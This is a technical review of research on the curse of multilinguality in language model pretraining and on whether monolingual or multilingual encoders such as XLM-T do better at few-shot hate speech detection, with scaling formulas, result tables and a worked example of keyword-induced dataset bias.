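In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in many more languages. They trained 1,989 monolingual and 8,454 multilingual models for 252 target languages, all small versions of the decoder GPT-2. They used 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text in the target language. All 252 languages had enough text for the smallest of these amounts, but only 28 had enough for the largest.

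Each multilingual model was also trained on a total of 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens from ten other languages. For each target language, Chang and colleagues trained some models with the ten most similar languages and others with the ten least similar. They kept the target-language text the same when they added the other languages, so a worse result can't be due to having less of it. Models with the same target language also used the same tokenizer for it, which removes the main confounding factor in comparisons with mBERT.

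They scored the models on how much probability they gave to unseen text in the target language. Such a score is hard to interpret, so they converted it into an amount of text. They began by fitting a curve to the monolingual models' scores:

score = c − a × x^(−b)

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of training tokens, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens towards c. They then looked up a multilingual model's score on the curve to find how much text a monolingual model would need to get the same score. If a model trained on 1 million tokens of the target language, plus other languages, scored as well as a monolingual model would with 1.22 million, adding the other languages helped as much as adding 22% more text in the target language.

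That was the average result for their largest models when they added 1 billion tokens in similar languages to 1 million in the target language. When the target language already had 1 billion tokens, the same addition made the model predict it only as well as a monolingual model trained on about 370 million tokens, or 63% less text.

With 10 million tokens in the target language, adding a billion tokens in other languages hurt all but the largest models. With 100 million, it hurt models of every size. The largest average gain was equivalent to having 33% more text, for languages with 1 million tokens. That is only 330,000 tokens, or a few novels, and Chang and colleagues point out that collecting more text in the language itself may be easier.

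The main limitation is that the largest models had only about 45 million parameters. For languages with a billion tokens, the drop in performance was equivalent to losing 88% of the text for the smallest models and 63% for the largest, so it could well shrink further in models of ordinary size. Chang and colleagues also warn that the effects on particular tasks may differ.

### A formula for larger models

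In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of experiment to models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their 774 training runs used MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in more than 400 languages. They too measured how well the models predict text, using the loss on unseen text, where lower is better. This loss is an average of the −log p errors used in pretraining, adjusted so that differences in vocabulary do not distort it.

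Their formula for the loss in a target language is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D_eff^β

where

- L is the loss
- N is the number of parameters in the model
- D_eff is the effective amount of training text, in tokens
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results

The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the text grows. Researchers already used this form for English. Longpre and colleagues changed the definition of the effective text, so that other languages count towards it and repeated text counts for less:

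D_eff = S(D_t) + τ_1 S(D_1) + τ_2 S(D_2) + τ_3 S(D_3) + τ_other S(D_other)

D_t is the number of training tokens in the target language. D_1, D_2 and D_3 are the token counts for three other languages that often appear alongside it in the training mixes, and D_other is the count for all remaining text. Each τ is a fitted weight for the value of a token in another language relative to one in the target language. At τ = 0.1, ten tokens in another language would be worth one in the target language.

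The function S discounts repetition. If U is the number of unique tokens available and D the number used in training, counting repeats, then

S(D) = D when D ≤ U

S(D) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ] when D > U

The constant λ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. If a language has 1 billion unique tokens and λ = 1, training on all of them four times gives S = 1 + (1 − e^(−3)) = 1.95 billion effective tokens. Further repetition cannot raise this above 2 billion. But adding 10 billion tokens from a language with plenty of text and a weight of 0.1 provides another 1 billion effective tokens.

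Longpre and colleagues tested the formula by predicting the loss for mixes of languages that they had left out when fitting it. The formula explained 82% of the variation. When they grouped all the other languages together, it explained only 66%, so which languages a model learns matters, not just how much text they supply.

They also found that multilingual training needs more computing power than monolingual training to reach the same loss. The extra computing power varies by language and is greatest for English, which gains less from other languages than they gain from it. Part of the difference comes from the vocabulary alone. Their fitted curves imply that a model with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of English, would have a loss of about 0.89 with an English vocabulary and 0.93 with a multilingual one. For French, a monolingual vocabulary and a multilingual one give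 almost the same loss.

### The price of adding languages

Longpre and colleagues fitted a second formula to measure the curse directly, using models trained on equal amounts of text in up to 50 languages:

L = L_∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D_t^β

K is the number of languages, and L_∞ plays the same role as E did before. The constants are fitted again. If φ is positive, each added language uses up some of the model's capacity. If ψ is negative, each language needs less text of its own because the others help. The fitted values are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so doubling the number of languages raises the term for model size by about 8% and lowers the term for text by about 3%. This curse of multilinguality is much milder than in the tiny models of Chang and colleagues.

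The formula also shows how to add languages without making the model worse at any of them. To cover four times as many languages, developers need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which leaves each language with 32% less text than before. The computation required is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of text, so it rises about 3.8 times (1.4 × 2.74).

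Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take four times as much compute as training one of them, so the single large model saves only about 4%. By the same rule, a multilingual model would have to be about 2.6 times as large to match a monolingual model in each of 50 languages, but it would need only about a third as much text per language. The saving in text is valuable for languages that have little of it, but for a language with plenty of text, the larger size is mostly a disadvantage because the model also takes more compute to run.

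The rule assumes developers use equal amounts of text in each language and have enough text to avoid repeating any. Neither assumption is realistic for a model of 100 languages.

### Does it help if the languages are related?

Longpre and colleagues also compared bilingual models with monolingual ones to see how much each language helps another. They measured only some of the pairs directly and estimated the rest. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other language. Pairs that shared a script or a language family did clearly better than those that didn't, but on average even languages with the same script interfered with each other slightly.

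In the small models of Chang and colleagues, similar languages helped more than dissimilar ones when the target language had 1 million tokens. Similar grammar explained most of this difference, and shared vocabulary added little. But when the target language had 100 million tokens or more, similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Russian as the main partner for a group of mostly Slavic languages. The two worked about equally well when the partner made up no more than half of the training text. Above that, when little text was left for the other languages, Russian was slightly better. A mix of English and Russian worked best. A related partner therefore seems to matter most when a language has very little text.

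### Adapting a multilingual model or starting afresh

Developers can also adapt an existing multilingual model to one language, as with the Spanish MrBERT. Longpre and colleagues compared this approach with training from scratch, using models with 2 billion parameters. The multilingual model they started from covered 420 languages.

The adapted model was better at first, but the one trained from scratch always caught up, after between 144 and 283 billion tokens depending on the language. Adapting a multilingual model is therefore more efficient when training on fewer than 144 billion tokens, and training from scratch is more efficient above 283 billion. This comparison doesn't count the training of the multilingual model itself, which is reasonable if someone has already released one. A multilingual model with different or shorter training would shift the range.

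Few languages have that much text. MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion unique tokens of English, 705 billion of Russian and 363 billion of French, but 125 billion of Chinese and only 7.9 billion of Hindi. Training on 144 billion tokens of Hindi would take about 18 passes through the Hindi text. Longpre and colleagues did not account for repeated text becoming less useful in this comparison.

The range also depends on model size. According to their fitted relationship, the computing power at which training from scratch catches up grows with N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters, so the number of tokens grows with N^0.65. For a model with 150 million parameters, about the size of TabiBERT, the range would fall to roughly 27 to 53 billion tokens. Many more languages would have enough text if the relationship also holds for encoders, which they did not test. TabiBERT's developers trained it on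 far more Turkish text than this, but it still performed only about as well as the multilingual mmBERT.

### Is noisy data to blame?

Foroutan and colleagues dispute the usual account of the curse of multilinguality. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them in English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. In one set of runs, each language's share of the remaining text matched its share of the web collection. In the other, they raised the share of small languages through temperature sampling, with nearly the same setting as XLM-R.

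The table shows the results in English. The benchmark scores are percentages averaged over several tasks, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

| Other languages | Loss, natural shares | Loss, temperature sampling | Benchmarks, natural shares | Benchmarks, temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

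Adding languages made no difference to English loss with natural shares but raised it slightly with temperature sampling. In the other languages, the loss also stayed stable with natural shares, and it rose by up to 0.1 with temperature sampling. Foroutan and colleagues blame the limited capacity of models, together with sampling that gives too much weight to small languages, whose web text is often of poor quality. They conclude that the number of languages is not the real problem.

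However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because temperature sampling also takes text away from large languages such as German and French, and Foroutan and colleagues think that English benefits from these. A direct test would clean up the text in the small languages and keep each language's share the same. The stable results with natural shares are also not very surprising, because the 400th language on the web has so little text that adding it barely changes the mix. And every run included at least 25 other languages, so the experiment doesn't compare these models with a monolingual one.

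Another of their experiments supports a more modest conclusion, that the amount of text in a language seems to matter more than its share for models with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained models of this size on 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added increasing amounts of English. The loss in the other languages hardly changed, even when English made up 60% of the total. When they instead kept the total at 100 billion tokens, so that English replaced other text, the loss in the other languages rose once English passed about 40%.

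The table also shows why loss is a poor substitute for task accuracy. With 25 other languages, the two sampling methods gave almost the same English loss, but their benchmark scores differed by seven points. A small difference in how well a model predicts the next word may have little to do with how well it separates hate speech from other posts. The figures from Chang and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues are therefore good evidence about what models learn from text, but only indirect evidence about how well they classify it.

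### Is there room for every language?

In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied mathematically how many numbers a vector needs for a model to represent many languages perfectly. They call a representation perfect if it meets two conditions. Within each language, the similarities between meanings must rank in the same order as in an ideal reference space, so that "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in German as well as in English. Each word must also be closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning, in any language.

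Bafna and colleagues proved that the extra vector length needed to handle more languages grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. In their proof, all languages share the same vector for a meaning, and a short extra vector attached to it identifies the language. These extra vectors must differ enough to tell the languages apart, but not so much that translations end up far from each other. The number of vectors that meet both conditions grows exponentially with their length. They show that 30 extra numbers would be enough for 7,000 languages, roughly as many as exist. The smaller BERT already uses 768 numbers per vector.

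The result rules out one explanation of the curse, that the vectors are too short to represent every language. It assumes that all languages share one set of meanings. A model also needs weights to work out what each word and sentence means, and the proof doesn't establish how many that takes for 7,000 languages. Nor does it show that ordinary training would find such an arrangement of vectors.

Bafna and colleagues also trained small four-layer encoders on up to 100 languages in eight setups that differed in the total amount of text, how they divided it and which languages they tested. The structure of the vectors deteriorated in four setups. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept a large amount of text as the number of languages grew. This fits the findings of Foroutan and colleagues, but Bafna and colleagues measured how the vectors were arranged, not how accurately the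 models performed a task.

### Task scores with the amount of text held constant

The most relevant experiment for encoders is in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*. Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on 4, 8 or 16 languages and compared them on actual tasks. These encoders process text as an image, so the languages don't have to share a limited vocabulary. Each language also had the same amount of text in every multilingual model. Neither the tokenizer nor having less text per language could therefore explain any drop in scores as the number of languages grew.

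Kesen and colleagues tested models on the four languages that all the models were trained on: English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian. With 86 million parameters, the 16-language model scored lower than the 4-language model on all five benchmarks, which included text classification, entity recognition and parsing. Adding languages in the Latin alphabet lowered scores about as much as adding languages in new scripts. A 16-language model with 307 million parameters had the best score on every benchmark.

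On the English benchmark GLUE, the monolingual English model scored 78.7, the 16-language model of the same size 73.3, and the larger 16-language model 79.6. The monolingual model was trained on four times as much English text as the other two, so the number of languages alone doesn't explain its 5.4-point lead over the multilingual model of the same size. The study didn't include a larger monolingual model, which might have beaten the larger multilingual one.

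A much smaller experiment gave a similar result. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a model with 1.5 million parameters to correct informal spellings, such as "tmrw" for "tomorrow". The model had no pretraining and learned only from labelled examples in up to twelve languages. On average, it achieved 31.2% of the possible improvement when trained on one language, 31.6% when trained on two and 19.1% when trained on all twelve. These averages exclude two languages in which the model never worked.

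Small models seem to have particular trouble with languages that have little text. In *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026) found that the predictions of small Qwen and Llama models differ more in these languages from those of their larger versions.

The encoders in the five-language hate speech study are small too. XLM-T has about 270 million parameters, but about 192 million of them are in its vocabulary table, which leaves about 80 million for the layers that process text. Kesen and colleagues found a loss at close to that size with only 16 languages, and XLM-T covers about 100. Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian all have well over a billion tokens of text on the web, so they have less to gain from other languages than Yoruba or Mongolian do. The pretraining evidence alone suggests that good monolingual encoders would have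 an advantage over XLM-T in these five languages, though XLM-T's additional training on tweets could offset it.

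## Which kind of model does better when labelled examples are few?

A model has to learn what counts as hate speech from labelled examples, because pretraining doesn't teach it. Unlike a monolingual model, a multilingual one can learn the task from labels in another language. English has by far the most labelled data. When Röttger and colleagues searched the largest public catalogue of hate speech datasets in May 2022, it listed 53 in English and 57 in 24 other languages combined. Their five-language study measured how much English labels help when only a few posts are labelled in the target language.

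### The design of the five-language study

Röttger and colleagues compared one monolingual encoder with XLM-T for each language. They chose datasets that define hate speech in roughly the same way, as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a religious or racial one, or at people for belonging to such a group.

| Language | Monolingual encoder | Dataset | Tweets | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
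| Spanish | RoBERTuito | BAS19_ES | 4,950 | 41.5% |
| Portuguese | BERTimbau | FOR19_PT | 5,670 | 31.5% |
| Hindi | Hindi BERT | HAS21_HI | 4,594 | 12.3% |
| Arabic | AraBERT v2 | OUS19_AR | 3,353 | 22.5% |
| Italian | UmBERTo | SAN20_IT | 8,100 | 41.8% |

They fine-tuned the monolingual encoders directly on these tweets. They did the same with XLM-T, and they also tried giving it a first round of fine-tuning on 20,000 English posts from one of three datasets:

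- Dynabench (DYN21_EN in the study), with 41,255 entries that annotators wrote to be difficult for hate speech classifiers, 53.9% of them hateful
- Founta (FOU18_EN), with 99,996 tweets, 5.0% of them hateful
- Kennedy (KEN20_EN), with 39,565 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, 29.3% of them hateful

A random sample of the tweets in Founta's dataset would have contained few hateful ones, so Röttger and colleagues kept all the hateful tweets and filled the rest of the sample with non-hateful ones. This raised the hateful share to 22%. They did the same with the comments in Kennedy's dataset, which raised the share to 50%.

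This makes five setups per language: the monolingual encoder, plain XLM-T, and XLM-T after each of the three English datasets. They fine-tuned every setup on 12 amounts of target-language data, from 10 tweets to 2,000. Scores from a small sample can depend heavily on which tweets are drawn, so they averaged the scores over ten random samples of each size. In total they trained 3,000 models (5 setups × 5 languages × 12 sizes × 10 samples).

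The models needed more labels than the smallest sample sizes suggest. Röttger and colleagues trained for five passes through the target-language tweets and kept the version that scored best on a development set of 500 more labelled tweets (300 in Arabic). Someone with only 20 labelled tweets would have no such set, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that labelling one has a cost.

The small samples also meant very little training. With batches of 16 tweets, five passes through 20 tweets adjust a model's weights only ten times, whereas three passes through 20,000 English posts adjust them 3,750 times. A low score at 20 tweets may reflect too little training as well as too little data.

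### From 20 to 200 labelled tweets

The table gives macro F1 on the held-out test sets, averaged over the five languages.

| Setup | 20 tweets | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual encoder | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| XLM-T | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| XLM-T, Dynabench first | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| XLM-T, Founta first | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
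| XLM-T, Kennedy first | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

With 20 tweets and no English data, no model scores above 0.50 in any language, which is about what a coin toss would score in Spanish or Italian. In Hindi, plain XLM-T stays at 0.47, the same score as a program that never flags anything, until it has more than 300 tweets.

English data helps most when there are few labelled examples in the target language. With 20 Italian tweets, XLM-T scores 0.40 without English data and 0.66 when it is also trained on Founta's English tweets. This gain of 0.26 is the largest in any language. In Hindi, the best English dataset adds only 0.08.

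The benefit of training on English first shrinks quickly as target-language labels accumulate. With 20 tweets, the monolingual encoders score on average 0.15 below the best English-first setup, but with 200 tweets they score only about 0.01 below it. In Portuguese, XLM-T scores 0.68 with Dynabench and 100 tweets, while BERTimbau needs 300 tweets to match it. The 20,000 English posts therefore replaced 200 Portuguese tweets, or 100 English posts for each Portuguese tweet. This is still worthwhile when the English labels already exist and the Portuguese ones don't.

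Founta's tweets worked best as preparation for small samples in four of the languages, perhaps because the test sets also consist of ordinary tweets. But in Spanish, Dynabench did clearly better at 20 tweets (0.66 against 0.59), so similarity of material can't fully explain the results. The choice of English dataset made much more difference on Multilingual HateCheck.

### The same labels for both models

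Despite these results, multilingual encoders do not seem to be better at learning from a few examples. When plain XLM-T and the monolingual encoders learned from exactly the same tweets, the monolingual encoder scored higher in 44 of 60 comparisons across five languages and 12 sample sizes. It scored lower in four and tied in 12. At 100 tweets, its average lead was about 0.05.

XLM-T's advantage with few labels therefore came from the English data. This fits the pretraining evidence, which suggested that good monolingual encoders would do better in languages with this much text.

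### Does the monolingual lead at 2,000 tweets hold up?

Röttger and colleagues found that when more target-language data was available, monolingual encoders tended to slightly outperform even XLM-T with English data. They report statistically significant differences in Spanish, Arabic and Italian.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment with the same models and datasets, using 20, 200 and 2,000 tweets. The table compares the two sets of results at 2,000 tweets. "English first" refers to the best of the three English-first setups.

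| Language | Monolingual, original | XLM-T, original | English first, original | Monolingual, rerun | XLM-T, rerun | English first, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Portuguese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Arabic | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Italian | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

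Goldzycher and colleagues regard their results as a confirmation, and they did find the same large benefit from English data at 20 tweets. But the monolingual lead at 2,000 tweets is less well supported. In the rerun, the monolingual encoders and plain XLM-T both average 0.71, and the monolingual encoder is ahead only in Spanish and Italian. In Hindi, it went from leading by 0.04 to trailing by 0.03.

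The scores also took more tweets to converge in the rerun. At 200 tweets, the monolingual encoders averaged 0.61, while all three English-first setups averaged 0.66. Much of the change comes from Arabic, where AraBERT's score at this size fell from 0.66 in the original study to 0.55 in the rerun. Because the same model and dataset can give such different results, 200 tweets is at best a rough estimate of when English data stops making a difference.

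The monolingual lead is most consistent in Spanish, whose encoder, RoBERTuito, was built for social media text. This makes it a closer match for XLM-T than, for example, BERTimbau, which was trained on web pages. A monolingual encoder may need to be built for social media text to beat a multilingual one already trained on millions of tweets, but one language is weak evidence for this.

Goldzycher and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether another kind of labelled data could replace labelled examples of English hate speech. They first fine-tuned the models on XNLI sentence pairs, then framed hate speech detection in the same form by asking whether "This text is hate speech" follows from a post.

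Because XNLI includes Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, the monolingual encoders for those languages could also be trained on it. On the held-out tests, this extra training stage almost always helped XLM-T but didn't help the monolingual encoders. English hate speech data helped XLM-T more than XNLI did in every case, so labels for the task itself seem to be more useful than further training on a different task.

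### How quickly do extra labels lose their value?

Röttger and colleagues summarised the held-out results with a regression, which fits a simple formula to the scores:

F = β₀ + β₁ ln N

F is macro F1, N is the number of target-language examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constants β₀ and β₁ are fitted separately for each setup and language. For Spanish, the fitted formulas are

RoBERTuito: F = 0.2879 + 0.0792 ln N

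XLM-T, Dynabench first: F = 0.5543 + 0.0363 ln N

Doubling N always adds β₁ × ln 2 to the score, whether the increase is from 10 to 20 tweets or from 1,000 to 2,000. For RoBERTuito that is 0.0792 × 0.693 = 0.0549, or 5.49 points out of 100. For XLM-T it is 2.52 points. RoBERTuito starts lower and improves faster, so at some point it catches up. Setting the two formulas equal gives

ln N = (0.5543 − 0.2879) / (0.0792 − 0.0363) = 6.21

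and so N is about 500.

In the actual scores, RoBERTuito caught up earlier: it was behind at 200 tweets (0.72 against 0.75) and just ahead at 300 (0.77 against 0.76). The formula explains 92% of the variation in RoBERTuito's scores, but the scores rise faster than predicted in the middle of the range and then flatten. At 2,000 tweets, the formula predicts 0.89, but the observed average is 0.84. In Portuguese, the fitted lines cross at about 830 tweets, but BERTimbau didn't overtake XLM-T with Dynabench until between 1,000 and 2,000. The crossing points are therefore only rough guides to how much data a monolingual encoder needs.

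Röttger and colleagues write that the benefits of more data "decrease exponentially", but their formula implies a slower decline. The gain from one more example is the slope of the curve:

dF/dN = β₁ / N

One more labelled tweet raises RoBERTuito's score by about 0.08 points when it has 100 tweets and by about 0.008 points when it has 1,000. The gain falls tenfold again at 10,000 tweets. An exponential decline would reach that point at 1,900, because the gain would fall tenfold every 900 tweets.

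For RoBERTuito, each further point of macro F1 takes about 13% more labelled tweets, so the number needed grows exponentially. One more point takes 13 more tweets at a sample size of 100 and 135 more at 1,000. This supports the paper's practical advice to label a small set first and check how much it helps before paying for more.

β₀ is the predicted score for one target-language example, because ln 1 = 0. They also interpret it as the expected score with no examples, but the logarithm of zero is undefined. Even the prediction for one example is an extrapolation, since their smallest samples had ten.

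The published coefficients for the monolingual encoders in Hindi, Arabic and Italian seem to be in the wrong order. The pair labelled Italian predicts a score of 0.60 at 2,000 tweets, which is what Hindi BERT scored, while the Italian encoder scored 0.79.

### Borrowing fewer, better examples

Most of the 20,000 English posts may be unnecessary. In *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) collected about 266,000 labelled posts from 14 datasets, two thirds of them in English. They used a multilingual encoder to turn every post into a vector. For each labelled post in the target language, they retrieved the posts in other languages with the closest vectors. They then fine-tuned XLM-T on the target-language and retrieved posts together.

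They tested this on the five datasets from the earlier study and on French, German and Turkish ones, with the same 12 sample sizes. The table shows macro F1, out of 100, averaged over all eight languages and 12 sizes.

| Labelled data added to the target-language examples | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0 |
| 20 retrieved posts | 63.1 |
| 200 retrieved posts | 65.9 |
| 2,000 retrieved posts | 66.6 |
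| 20,000 retrieved posts | 65.7 |
| First round on 20,000 English posts, best of three datasets | 66.5 |

Two hundred well-chosen posts provided nearly all the benefit of 20,000 from a single English dataset, and retrieving more than 2,000 made the results slightly worse. In Spanish, the first round on English data was clearly better on average than retrieval (73.0 against 70.5 at best). In Turkish, it was only slightly better, and retrieval scored higher (80.8 against 80.3) when Ghorbanpour and colleagues also selected posts that were less similar to one another.

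Retrieving posts only from the English datasets worked about as well as retrieving from all of them, perhaps because English dominates the collection. Some of the examples that Ghorbanpour and colleagues examined are good matches, such as Spanish and English insults telling someone to shut up, but others share only a topic or a keyword.

The study included no monolingual encoders. The results labelled "Mono" in its tables are for XLM-T fine-tuned on one language. The study therefore strengthens the case for multilingual models when labels are few, but doesn't compare them with monolingual ones. With 2,000 Spanish tweets plus retrieved posts, XLM-T scored about 81 points, whereas RoBERTuito had scored 84 on the same dataset in both earlier studies.

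### Other tasks

In medicine, labels are scarce because only experts can supply them. Naguib, Tannier and Névéol (2024), in *Few-shot clinical entity recognition in English, French and Spanish*, fine-tuned encoders on 100 labelled sentences. They estimate that annotating that many clinical sentences takes one or two hours. The task was to find names in general text, or terms such as diseases and body parts in medical text. Unlike Röttger and colleagues, the researchers had no separate development set and held back 20 of the 100 sentences to decide when to stop training.

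In French, the monolingual CamemBERT-large beat the large version of XLM-R on all five datasets, by between 0.6 and 3.3 points of F1. The two largest leads were on medical text. In the other two languages, the result depended on which monolingual encoder they used:

- In English, RoBERTa-large scored higher than XLM-R on three of five datasets, with one tie, but BERT-large scored lower on all five.
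- In Spanish, TulioBERT scored higher than XLM-R on three of four datasets, but BETO scored lower on three of four.

Naguib and colleagues used one fixed random sample of sentences for their main results and didn't repeat the training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. The consistent lead in French is more convincing. The results suggest that a good monolingual encoder can learn more from 100 sentences than XLM-R can, but a weaker one may not.

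*Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) also found that which kind of model did better depended on the language. It compared encoders on a task recast as question answering, where the model extracts the answer from a text. Monolingual encoders did better in English and French, and multilingual ones did better in Dutch. In English, encoders first trained on SQuAD, a large English question-answering dataset, did better at every sample size, and the difference was greatest when the sample was small. Monolingual English encoders can also use SQuAD, so a first round of fine-tuning favours multilingual models only when the extra labels are in a different language from the target.

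The most closely matched comparison of the two kinds of model comes from speech. Ziki, Beyers and van der Merwe (2026), in *Does language matter for spoken word classification?*, trained models to distinguish 25 new words using five recordings of each. They gave the monolingual and multilingual models the same architecture and number of training steps. The multilingual model was trained on English, German, French and Catalan, and each monolingual model on one of these.

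| Language | Monolingual accuracy | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| German | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| French | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| Catalan | 93.6% | 93.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The multilingual model usually did better in languages that were new to all the models, though never by more than six points. Ziki and colleagues suspect this was partly because it was trained on more hours of unique recordings, whatever their language. But speech models don't have a text tokenizer, so this comparison leaves out one of the main disadvantages of multilingual encoders.

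Multilingual models can also combine labels from several languages in one round of fine-tuning. *CardioLM* (2026) did this for cardiology texts in seven European languages, with over 400,000 annotations of diseases, symptoms, medications and procedures. The large XLM-R, fine-tuned on all seven languages together, had the best F1 for nearly every language and type of term, and beat the strongest monolingual model by up to 0.13. Although this test used many examples, it suggests that labels from other languages can remain useful well beyond 2,000 examples when they follow the same scheme. Hate speech datasets rarely share a scheme, since different groups collect them for different purposes.

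Many languages have no monolingual encoder, so a multilingual model trained on English labels is the natural starting point. A modest number of labelled examples in the target language can improve it considerably. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) fine-tuned mBERT on English to recognise claims that need a citation. Adding 500 labelled examples in Albanian raised the model's accuracy in that language by 11.5 percentage points.

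## Why can a high held-out score hide a weak model?

Most of the scores so far come from held-out test sets, which share a platform, period, search keywords and annotators with the training data, and often authors too. Any of these shared traits can create a dataset-specific feature, which is a pattern that predicts the labels in that dataset but not in the task at large. A classifier that has learned such a pattern does well on the held-out test because the same pattern appears there.

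Researchers often use the word "overfitting" for two different problems, and a held-out set detects only one of them. In ordinary overfitting, the model has only memorised its training tweets, so it scores much lower on new ones. If the model instead relies on a dataset-specific feature, there is no such gap, because the feature is equally common in both parts of the dataset. Collecting more tweets in the same way doesn't help, since the new tweets contain the feature too.

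### An invented example

Suppose researchers want to build a hate speech dataset. Random tweets contain very little hate speech, so they search by keyword. One keyword is "ferry", because a dispute over migrants arriving by ferry is attracting a lot of abuse. Their other keywords bring in mostly harmless tweets. They collect 1,000 tweets, and annotators mark 300 as hateful. The word "ferry" appears in 240 of the hateful tweets and in 70 of the other 700.

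Now take a rule that flags every tweet containing "ferry" and ignores everything else. Its accuracy is

accuracy = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − b)

where h is the share of tweets that are hateful, a is the share of hateful tweets containing the word, and b is the share of harmless tweets containing it. Here that gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.87. A random held-out set of 200 tweets would have roughly the same a and b, so the rule would score about 87% there too.

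A year later the dispute is over, and someone runs the rule on tweets from a port city. If 30% of the tweets are again hateful, and "ferry" now appears in one tweet in ten, whether hateful or not, accuracy falls to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, which is lower than the 0.70 a program would score by never flagging anything.

The table also includes a second classifier, which does not use the word "ferry". In both places, it finds 75% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

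| Classifier | Held-out accuracy | Held-out macro F1 | Port city accuracy | Port city macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ferry" rule | 87.0% | 0.85 | 66.0% | 0.47 |
| Second classifier | 85.5% | 0.83 | 85.5% | 0.83 |

The worse classifier scores higher on the held-out test. Real models combine many features, so they rarely fail this completely, but a similar pattern can produce a small lead on a held-out test.

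### Search keywords

A widely used dataset of about 16,000 tweets, collected by Waseem and Hovy, has almost exactly this flaw. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared it with five other datasets of abusive posts. Only 44% of the abusive tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset contained an openly abusive word, which should have made the dataset hard to classify. Yet FastText, a simple text classifier, reached a macro F1 of 80.5 on it, well above FastText's scores on the two other datasets with little open abuse.

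Waseem and Hovy collected tweets by searching for words likely to accompany abuse, and many of the tweets they found were about whether women should commentate on football. The words most closely associated with abuse in their dataset included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In Founta's tweets, which are closer to a random sample, the top ten were all insults, slurs or swear words.

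Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText on Waseem and Hovy's data and ran it on 500 other tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of the tweets as abusive. A manual check found that at most 5% of the 500 were, so at least 13 of every 14 flags were false alarms. The researchers also removed 25 topic words from the original dataset and retrained the model, which lowered the held-out score from 80.5 to 74.7. They looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words, so others probably still raise the score.

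They recommend testing a classifier on a dataset other than the one its training examples came from. The table, based on their results, keeps the test set fixed and changes the training data.

| Test set | How the posts were found | Macro F1, trained on same dataset | Best macro F1, trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | near-random | 88.2 | 84.7 |
| Founta (Twitter) | near-random | 87.3 | 85.8 |
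| Razavi (mixed) | near-random | 83.3 | 76.2 |
| Warner (mixed) | by topic | 71.8 | 66.1 |
| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | by topic | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | by topic | 70.4 | 62.5 |

Waseem and Hovy's dataset has by far the largest difference, at almost 16 points. A change of platform can't be the main reason, because the best outside training data for this dataset also came from Twitter. Wikipedia comments and Founta's tweets could also replace each other with little loss, despite coming from different platforms. Different ideas of what counts as abuse may contribute, although Wiegand and colleagues reduced every dataset to the same two classes.

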